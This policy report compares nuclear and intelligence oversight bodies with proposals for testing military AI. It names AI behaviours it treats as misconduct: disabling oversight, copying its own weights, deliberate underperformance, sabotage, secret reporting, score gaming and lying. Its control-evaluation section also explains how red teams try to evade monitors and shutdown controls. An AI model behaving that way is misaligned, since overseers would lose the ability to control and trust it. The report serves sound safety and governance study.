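During the Cold War the US government shielded nuclear weapons production from outside checks, and plant workers and nearby communities suffered serious harm, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight of the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2026). In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which covers ten Energy Department sites where contractors handle plutonium, radioactive waste and explosives. The board's budget is about $30 million a year, according to the trade publication Exchange Monitor. The board can demand reports and issue subpoenas, and the energy secretary must reply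 publicly to its recommendations but may reject them.

Advice alone has sometimes led to safety improvements. In 2009 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board warned that an earthquake and fire at the plutonium building in Los Alamos, New Mexico, could expose people outside the site to far more radiation than the Department of Energy's guideline allowed. The department accepted the recommendation, and the laboratory removed combustible material, limited the amount of plutonium at risk and strengthened parts of the building. The department rejected a 2019 recommendation on its tritium plant in South Carolina. The board then required yearly reports on safety upgrades there, but did not receive the one due in April 2026.

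In May 2018, the Department of Energy limited the access of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) by issuing Order 140.1 on how department staff should deal with the board. DNFSB's *Impacts of Department of Energy Order 140.1* (2018) lists four ways the order cut the board's mandate. The order excused some employees and contractors from cooperating, defined "public health and safety" to exclude people on the sites, closed some facilities to the board, and withheld documents that officials had written before reaching a decision. Defense Daily reported that, according to the board's technical director, the order could reduce the number of weapons facilities open to the board by about 70 per cent. The board could have used its subpoena power, but its chairman, Bruce Hamilton, told lawmakers that such tools slow the work down.

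The department argued that its old manual had blurred the line between the department, which owns the sites and regulates itself, and the board, which is an outside adviser. GAO's *DOE and the Safety Board Should Collaborate to Develop a Written Agreement* (2020) found that parts of the order contradicted the law in force when the department issued it. Before that report came out, Congress had clarified the board's rights in December 2019 and the department had replaced the order in June 2020. The two agencies signed a written agreement in February 2022, almost four years after the dispute began.

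That settlement broke down within a few years. Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reports that a departure in October 2025 left only one of the board's five seats filled. In March 2026 two senior department officials told managers at the sites to withhold draft standards and internal deliberations from the board. If a manager thought a request might exceed the board's remit, headquarters and its lawyers had to review it first. The officials pointed out that the board only advises, that not every building on a weapons site is a defence nuclear facility, and that the law excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the board's functions.

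DNFSB (2026) replied in April that the law requires access to whatever "the Board considers necessary". The sentence after the exclusion on atomic weapons also entitles the board to any information about those weapons that it needs for its work. The 2019 amendment forbids the board to publish deliberations, which would make little sense if the board had no right to receive them. The board seems to have the stronger argument on these points, but that did not restore its access.

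The department explicitly refused eight requests in the first half of 2026, and DNFSB (2026) told Congress that its difficulties were "the most significant in its history". The board could not finish reviewing electrical testers at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons and stray current could reach a nuclear explosive. It also received reports from the Nevada site with passages blacked out. The energy secretary had not answered the April letter by 10 July, and the department did not immediately comment when Exchange Monitor covered the dispute in *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026). In late November, Neugeboren (2026) reported on the dispute in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site*.

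### Britain's two nuclear regulators

Britain has the closest existing model for two-track evaluation, because it divides defence nuclear safety between a civilian regulator and a military one. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is independent of the Ministry of Defence and licenses sites such as Aldermaston, where a state-owned company makes warheads. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (DNSR) is part of the ministry and is the lead regulator at sites without a licence (ONR, 2024). ONR's *General Agreement Between Ministry of Defence and Office for Nuclear Regulation*, an earlier version of the arrangement, sets out which laws defence is exempt from and how the ministry regulates itself where they don't apply.

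ONR's *Letter of Understanding Between the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026) gives each regulator its own role and commits them to exchanging information so that each can learn from the other's findings. The boundary between their roles depends on the law and the status of each site. A similar boundary would be harder to draw for AI because the shared model is part of the deployed system, and a fault could come from the model or from the rest of the system.

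ONR can give orders as well as advice. In 2012 the company at Aldermaston found corrosion in the steel structure of a manufacturing building, and ONR served a legal notice requiring improvements. Military needs still affect ONR's work. It tells its inspectors that regulating defence sites is "not straightforward", partly because the government gives priority to keeping a nuclear-armed submarine at sea at all times. ONR thus acknowledges the pressure, but this does not show that an inspector has ever overlooked a fault.

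The military half of the system is much harder to judge from outside. Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (2021) argues that good safety management "safeguards defence capability", which is a reason to expect an internal regulator to take its job seriously. For about a decade the ministry published the regulator's annual reports, which repeatedly warned of a shortage of qualified nuclear staff, but it stopped in 2017, citing national security. The regulator may have been just as strict since then, but the public can no longer check whether the ministry has fixed the shortage.

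### Overseeing intelligence agencies

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees how British intelligence agencies and police intercept messages and hack devices. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, one of the commissioner's judges must approve a minister's warrant for the most intrusive methods before it takes effect, except in urgent cases. The act also created a Technology Advisory Panel of outside scientists, because few judges can follow every new method. The panel advises on how changing technology affects the use of these powers and how agencies could intrude less on privacy. It is hard to find public examples of the panel changing a particular method.

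In 2019 the commissioner learned that MI5, the domestic security service, had been keeping intercepted data without proper controls on copying and deletion. He concluded that MI5 had broken the law, sent in inspectors and demanded more assurance before his judges approved new warrants. But MI5 had known of the problem well before it told him. The tribunal that hears complaints against the agencies ruled in 2023 that serious failings dated back to late 2014. In the meantime, judges had approved warrants based on incorrect assurances. Their right to see any document did not help, because they did not know there was a problem to ask about.

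The American Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews programmes that are already running. After Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents in 2013, the board examined the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records. A majority of its members concluded in January 2014 that the programme lacked a legal basis and should end, and Congress ended it the following year. The board was one of many critics, so its influence on that decision is uncertain. Lawfare cites David Medine, the board's chair at the time, as saying that its early investigations also led to the declassification of more than 100 facts.

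In 2024 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a cleared oversight body, asked for comments on AI in counterterrorism. The privacy group EPIC urged it to define AI broadly and mentioned language models that summarise large amounts of data. Because the board's expertise is in law and privacy, it was better placed to ask whether a use was lawful or wise (level 4) than to measure how often a model makes mistakes.

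In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it without a quorum. Two of them sued, alleging that the "sole purpose" of the dismissals was to deprive the board of a quorum, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. A district judge ruled for them in May, writing that letting the president remove members at will would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. The White House said that the Constitution gives the president the power to remove them. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Firing of Federal Privacy Board Democrats Reinstated* reports that an appeals court suspended the ruling in July because the law that created the board does not explicitly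 protect its members from dismissal.

Travis LeBlanc, one of the dismissed members, told Just Security that the loss also worried Europeans about an agreement that protects their personal data in the United States, because its assurances relied substantially on the board's reports. An ally that relies on American military AI could have a similar interest in independent oversight of it.

### Conditions for access and influence

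Both the 2018 order and the 2026 memorandum gave the Energy Department more say over what fell within the board's remit. Who applies a right of access therefore matters more than how it is worded. If an intelligence agency can decide what counts as part of an AI system, it might give an evaluator the model's answers but withhold the database behind them. As the MI5 case shows, the agency also needs a duty to report its own failures, because an evaluator can't ask about a tool it doesn't know exists.

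An overseer with its own technical staff can find problems that the agency has not looked for. The DNFSB's scientists and engineers inspected the Nevada tunnels where the Department of Energy sets off explosives next to nuclear material, in experiments designed not to start a nuclear chain reaction. They found signs of repeated movement along geological faults, and in 2024 the board told the energy secretary that nobody had evaluated whether those faults were still active. The department had a duty to respond, and in December 2024 it said that it was developing plans to investigate. The board could not make it act, however, and Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab* (2026) reports that, according to the board, no substantive action had followed.

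Others can add pressure only if an oversight body publishes its work. The DNFSB must tell Congress every six months which requests the department has refused, so legislators know that the Pantex review did not go ahead, though they can't learn from the report whether the testers are safe. The American boards' failures are well documented because the boards publish, while DNSR could have had worse ones without the public knowing. Ranking the five bodies by their known failures would therefore favour those that publish less.

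The DNFSB had a legal right of access, its own engineers, a public record and a department that was required to answer it, but it still lost much of its access in 2026. These conditions may be necessary, but they are evidently not sufficient. By October 2025 neither American board had a quorum, although Congress had not abolished either. An overseer also needs members whom the government it examines cannot easily remove, and seats which that government cannot easily leave empty. CAISI, which tests models by agreement with developers and has had to stop publishing its assessments, has weaker formal protection than either board had.

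### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear sites change slowly. People have known about the faults in the Nevada tunnels since at least 1989, so a warning from 2024 still applies two years later. When the department took 25 months to replace the 2018 order, most of the buildings the board wanted to inspect were still there. A similar delay would ruin an AI evaluation, because the system would have changed by the time the evaluator got access. The Pentagon, for example, replaced the model inside its Maven targeting platform within months.

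Nuclear inspectors also know many of the hazards in advance and can compare a building with written standards, such as limits on radiation doses. AI evaluators have no agreed limit on how often an AI adviser may invent facts or overlook a conflict between reports. An agency that disliked a result could therefore dispute the pass mark as well as the finding. Even established standards can change. In 2026 the Energy Department was revising its nuclear safety rules without showing the board many of the drafts.

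The nuclear bodies also have a narrower task than overseeing nuclear weapons as a whole. The DNFSB checks whether work at the plants endangers employees and neighbours. It does not judge warhead designs or whether anyone should use the weapons. Its history shows that civilians can work with some of the state's most closely guarded secrets, but provides little evidence of whether they can judge how well a military system performs in war.

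Inspections of AI may also have less political support. The Arms Control Association attributes the reforms that produced the board to pressure from workers and citizens and to revelations of reckless practice. Those workers and citizens lived near the plants and could vote, but many of the people whom a faulty targeting tool would endanger live in other countries and have no representative in the legislature that would have to order an inspection.

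The British surveillance commissioner's work is a closer parallel to AI evaluation in pace, because surveillance methods also change quickly. Most of the warrants that his judges approve last six months. An agency that wants to keep using a method after that has to justify it again, so the judges can regularly ask what has changed.

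## Proposals for cleared and two-track evaluation

Several American arrangements for testing AI models on secret networks date from 2026. Most cover models that companies sell to the public, although agencies could use the same testers and secure rooms to examine their own systems. Other proposals would change the armed forces' test procedures, or divide the work between a civilian body and a military one. The designs differ in who sees the system, who learns the result and what happens if the system does badly.

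### Cleared testing in a civilian institute

CAISI's arrangement keeps a civilian body in charge. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, a company gives CAISI a model to test before release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies may take part in the testing, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of agency experts that CAISI convenes. CAISI can test the model again after release. Any improvements the company then makes to its product are voluntary, and the announcement includes no commitment to publish results.

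The agreements "support" testing in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* goes further and reports that such testing will take place. A classified network is useful even for testing a commercial model, because some of the questions are classified. A weapons designer who asks a chatbot about warheads needs classified knowledge to tell whether the answer is right. Such a test is still level 1, since the worry is that an outsider could get the same answer.

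An agreement with a developer can't give CAISI access to an agency's deployed system (level 3). An agency with doubts about one of its own tools could invite CAISI to evaluate it, but the announcement neither offers nor excludes this service.

The British institute has similar links. Its 2025 partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory covers the risks of frontier AI, and the government also expected the institute to draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. These links give the institute colleagues with clearances and knowledge of military work, but no right to test the ministry's own tools.

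Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, provide a working example of cleared testing. In 2024 the NNSA began testing Claude in a classified setting to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Its experts later helped Anthropic identify signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power or medicine. Anthropic used these signs to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations, and tested it on invented examples. In August 2025 the company announced that the classifier had been 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests and was already running on Claude's traffic.

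The NNSA kept its secrets, and Anthropic got a safeguard it could use in public. But neither had much reason to hide a bad result, because the danger they were looking for came from members of the public. An agency whose own system failed a test would find it harder to disclose the result.

### The NSA's classified benchmark

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks. The process has five steps:

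1. The NSA, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. They consult other offices, including NIST, and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building crosses the threshold.
3. The NSA's director decides. A model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer may give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
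5. The government and the developer choose those partners, which may include operators of critical infrastructure.

The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers, but the order does not require a public report. Crossing the threshold carries no automatic penalty, and the order expressly avoids creating a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary process could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the government can evidently pressure a company without using this process.

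Lawyers at Ropes & Gray point out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the secret criteria. They also expect that foreign companies and their governments may hesitate to send models to an American intelligence agency. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August, in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, that the NSA's deputy director had not said which companies were taking part.

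The order's timing may be its most useful feature for military users. The Pentagon wants to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. If it took all 30 days, and the NSA had received the model 30 days before any partner, government testers would have at least 60 days with the model before soldiers started using it. But the order directs the NSA to measure skill at cyber operations, and a model that scores very highly on that could still give terrible advice to a headquarters.

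Mingyan (Iris) Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA's director controls both the standard and the verdict, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu would have the Pentagon appoint third-party assessors from federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), which are independent organisations that do research for a government sponsor. NIST would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner after consulting the NSA and the cyber agency. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors check cloud services before agencies authorise them.

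Liu's changes would make the NSA's verdicts easier to trust, but the process would remain at level 1. The order mentions the government's national security systems only to improve their defences against cyberattack, and has no provision for testing how AI behaves inside them.

### Who tests what the government itself uses?

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed three days after the order, does cover the state's own use. It directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to test what they adopt. Their systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so a system that had escaped its operators' control would not meet this requirement.

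The memorandum gave the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work. White House officials review the methods before any publication. The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes a test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money.

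These provisions leave level 3 to the state's own testers. The memorandum does not mention CAISI and is not addressed to the Commerce Department. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the national security agencies are to build their own "assurance infrastructure", including independent evaluation. But the memorandum's public text does not require testers to be independent of the agency whose system they test. A classified annex, due by early September, may contain further duties.

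The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives civilians a small role. According to Pistillo and Stix, it asked NIST and CAISI to work with the Pentagon and the intelligence director's office to refine the Pentagon's responsible AI frameworks and produce an assurance standard for the intelligence agencies. CAISI therefore has an official role in writing rules for the government's own use, but not in carrying out the tests. It is unclear how that task fits with the 2026 memorandum, which gave similar work to the NSA and the intelligence director.

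### Civilian methods inside military testing

Pistillo and Stix wrote their 2025 memorandum to influence that guidance. They propose that the armed forces and intelligence agencies keep doing the testing but use methods that frontier evaluators developed. Their four recommendations cover what to test, when to test, how to judge the results and how to write the contracts.

Military testers would look for at least eight kinds of behaviour:

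- disabling the means of oversight
- trying to copy the model's own weights elsewhere
- underperforming on purpose
- sabotaging a task or system
- secretly reporting information to others
- gaming a score
- secretly gaining access to restricted tools
- lying about facts or about its own actions

Pistillo and Stix compare this to a background check, which can turn up reasons for distrust but can't prove that someone will behave well. Since a clean result could be wrong, they also want control evaluations, in which testers assume the model is working against them and check whether the safeguards would still hold. A human team plays the model and tries to get past its monitors, access limits and shutdown controls. The result is reassuring only if the team is at least as good at evasion as the model could be, and if the safeguards work as well in real use as in the test.

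The tests would begin in developmental T&E, where a misbehaving model can do little damage. If the results were good enough, operational testing would follow, starting with unclassified information and a mundane task such as automating documents. The model would get more sensitive work and wider permissions only gradually. A weaker but trusted model could monitor its output. If the monitor flagged something, testers would stop the test, save a copy of the situation and run thousands of simulations from it to see what the model might have done next.

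Before any of this, the agency would write its acceptable failure rates into the Testing and Evaluation Master Plan, the document that governs a military test programme. The limits would depend on the circumstances of the failures as well as their number. A model that deceives people after testers have given it a hostile goal is less alarming than one that does so unprompted. Pistillo and Stix admit that nobody can yet set a precise threshold for scheming, so they would use the limits to identify clearly intolerable results.

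Setting a limit in advance matters because weak results can look acceptable afterwards. Suppose an agency wants to be 95 per cent confident that a model secretly reports information in less than 1 per cent of cases. In 1,000 independent tests, the agency can accept at most four such reports. An official with no preset limit might see nine, calculate a rate of 0.9 per cent and pass the model. But a model with a true rate of exactly 1 per cent would produce nine or fewer reports nearly half the time.

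The fourth recommendation would help enforce the limits. The Pentagon buys much of its frontier AI through "other transaction" agreements, which let the government and the company negotiate most of the terms. Such an agreement can pay for a prototype and can lead to a production contract if an official finds that the prototype has met its success metrics. Pistillo and Stix would include the limits on scheming in those metrics, so a company whose model exceeded the limits would not get the production contract.

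This is the most practical of the proposals, because it uses procedures, contracts and secure rooms that the Pentagon already has. Its main weakness is that the buyer would set the limits, run the tests and decide whether the model had passed. A department under orders to deploy within 30 days could choose generous limits or very few tests. A written plan would at least let a congressional auditor check later whether officials had followed it. Apart from any such audit, the public would learn little, because the proposal does not require publication.

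### Two tracks and a duty to pass on findings

On paper, the United States had a two-track system for level 1 until June 2026. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 put the civilian institute in charge of voluntary unclassified testing. It assigned classified testing for cyber risks to the NSA and for nuclear risks to the Energy Department. If any of the three found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the civilian institute would tell the developer. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum.

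A similar division could cover military use. The outline below combines parts that exist elsewhere, such as the agreement between Britain's two nuclear regulators to exchange findings and the American law that lets the Pentagon use other agencies' AI assessments. The deadlines and reporting duties in it are illustrative.

1. The developer tells both testers which version it is supplying and what it has changed for the government.
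2. The civilian body tests the shared model, including on invented military tasks (level 2), and sends its full results to the defence tester.
3. The defence tester repeats a sample of those tests on the military version, then examines the whole system with its real data and users.
4. When the defence tester finds a fault, it has 20 working days to check whether a harmless, unclassified example also produces it. If one does, the example goes to the civilian body and the developer.
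5. The ministry decides whether to use the system. If it goes ahead despite a serious fault, it explains its reasons to a committee of legislators with access to secrets.
6. The civilian body publishes its own results, and both bodies report each year how many findings they passed on.

The duty to pass on findings makes this more than two separate test programmes. Suppose that each body has an even chance of finding a certain fault in the shared model. If they test independently and share their results, there is a 75 per cent chance that both will learn of the fault. Without sharing, the army would have only a 50 per cent chance of learning of it. The gain would be smaller if both bodies used similar tests, because they would tend to miss the same faults.

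Civilian evaluators already have a channel for passing findings to the military, because the NSA and the Pentagon's AI office belong to the TRAINS Taskforce. Passing findings from the military to civilians is harder, partly because a fault may be valuable to the agency that finds it. If the NSA learned that a certain phrase makes a commercial model leak its files, it might want to use the phrase against a foreign army that runs the same model. The US government faces the same conflict over flaws in ordinary software. Since 2017 it has had a published process in which several agencies, including the Commerce Department, weigh whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Faults in AI models could go through a similar process, though the public would rarely know how often agencies chose to keep a fault secret.

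The June executive order offers another precedent, a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies find software vulnerabilities and distribute repairs. Extending it to faults in models would be a modest change, but a model is harder to repair than a program. The developer may have to train a new version, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no supplier can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The defence tester would therefore have a chance to repeat its tests before each repair reached military users.

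The outline also depends on the agency reporting its own failures honestly. British judges had wide access to MI5's records and still missed a serious problem that the service had not reported to them. A yearly count of findings would partly address this, because legislators would notice if a large defence programme kept reporting none.

### Cleared outsiders

A government could also hire testers from outside the agency that uses the system. Liu names four possible centres:

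- the MITRE National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

All four already have staff, secure rooms and Pentagon contracts, so they avoid most of the delays a newcomer would face. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Liu's article for the Federation of American Scientists proposes that they assess commercial models under the June order, but they would be at least as well suited to testing deployed systems. But they depend on the Pentagon, and a centre that has worked for one sponsor for decades may find it awkward to report that a programme the sponsor favours is unsafe.

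Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know more about scheming and are independent of the Pentagon, but they would need clearances, a sponsor and a secure place to work. NSPM-11 might help, because it directs officials to start building a reserve of AI specialists from outside government who can assist with national security problems. It does not say whether members of the reserve would test deployed systems, or whether they could report to anyone except the agency that called them up.

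JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the US government since 1960, shows that cleared advisers can be independent but are vulnerable to losing their funding. Its members hold clearances, choose their own colleagues and have often criticised ideas that officials liked. In 2019 the Pentagon office responsible for JASON's contract let the contract lapse, and the group survived largely because the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) stepped in. An evaluator would be harder to silence if several agencies paid for it or if the legislature funded it directly.

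### How the designs meet the objections

The table sets the designs against five common objections to civilian evaluation of military AI.

| Design | Secrecy | Sovereignty | Independence | Capacity | Fit to mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared team in a civilian institute | Needs clearances and an invitation | The agency can refuse | Separate from the user, but exposed to the White House | Few staff and a small budget | Weak unless military specialists join in |
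| NSA benchmark | Easy for the tester, opaque to everyone else | Keeps control in the state, but may deter foreign developers | Weak, since one official has so much authority | Strong in cyber operations | Poor for most military tasks |
| Civilian methods inside T&E | Testers already have access | No conflict | Weak, because the buyer is the judge | Depends on training testers to detect scheming | Strong |
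| Two tracks | Only harmless examples need to cross | The ministry keeps the decision | Strong for the shared model, weaker for the deployed system | Two teams, plus people to pass findings on | Strong if results arrive before deployment |
| Cleared outsiders | Easy for research centres, slow for private bodies | The agency chooses them and can end the contract | Depends on who pays | Good at research centres, scarce elsewhere | Varies with experience |

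No design does well in every column, but some could be combined. Pistillo and Stix's procedure could supply the tests for the military half of a two-track system, and a research centre could repeat a sample of them. That would reduce the buyer's power to judge itself without giving an outsider a veto. None of the designs can determine whether a use is lawful or wise (level 4), but all could provide evidence to the people who must decide.

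Money and staff would probably determine which parts are built first. The armed forces could add tests for scheming to an existing programme within months. A duty to send findings to civilians would need an agreement between agencies, and giving civilians the right to enforce that duty would probably need a statute.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the promised auditors

By early December 2026 the American government and the largest AI companies were setting up further checks on AI systems. President Trump and the companies' chief executives had signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. iDNES.cz (2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding,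 but it has no legal force.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced a few days later, coordinates the government's side. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the group adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days to finish its work, which gives it until about 12 February 2027. The group asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last area could include military systems, but the published description doesn't mention them.

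Two of the Super Intelligence Force's four leaders come from the security side of government, and the other two head the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the force and helps run its working group on the accord, and that Emil Michael of the Pentagon is building the system through which companies will warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems. Michael has argued that the Pentagon deploys too little AI, and his department buys the models. If a company reported a fault that affected military users, he would be well placed to warn those users, but he would also have a reason to play it down.

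On 3 December the force met the companies and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, gives the main ones:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring models |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

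The companies present were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their controls are meant to stop models from getting into technical systems in unexpected ways, and are clearly a response to the summer's incidents. CNA does not mention military or intelligence use. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) had reported that the White House and companies were also developing secret safety measures, so the public terms may be incomplete.

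An auditor could still help military users indirectly by finding a fault in the shared model. But an auditor who works for a developer will usually see only what the developer can see, and Anthropic, for example, could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov. The accord's test also suits a state customer poorly. If a developer trained a model to object to surveillance, and the model secretly reported an intelligence operation as a result, it might be working as its designers intended. The auditor could then pass a model that caused the agency a serious problem.
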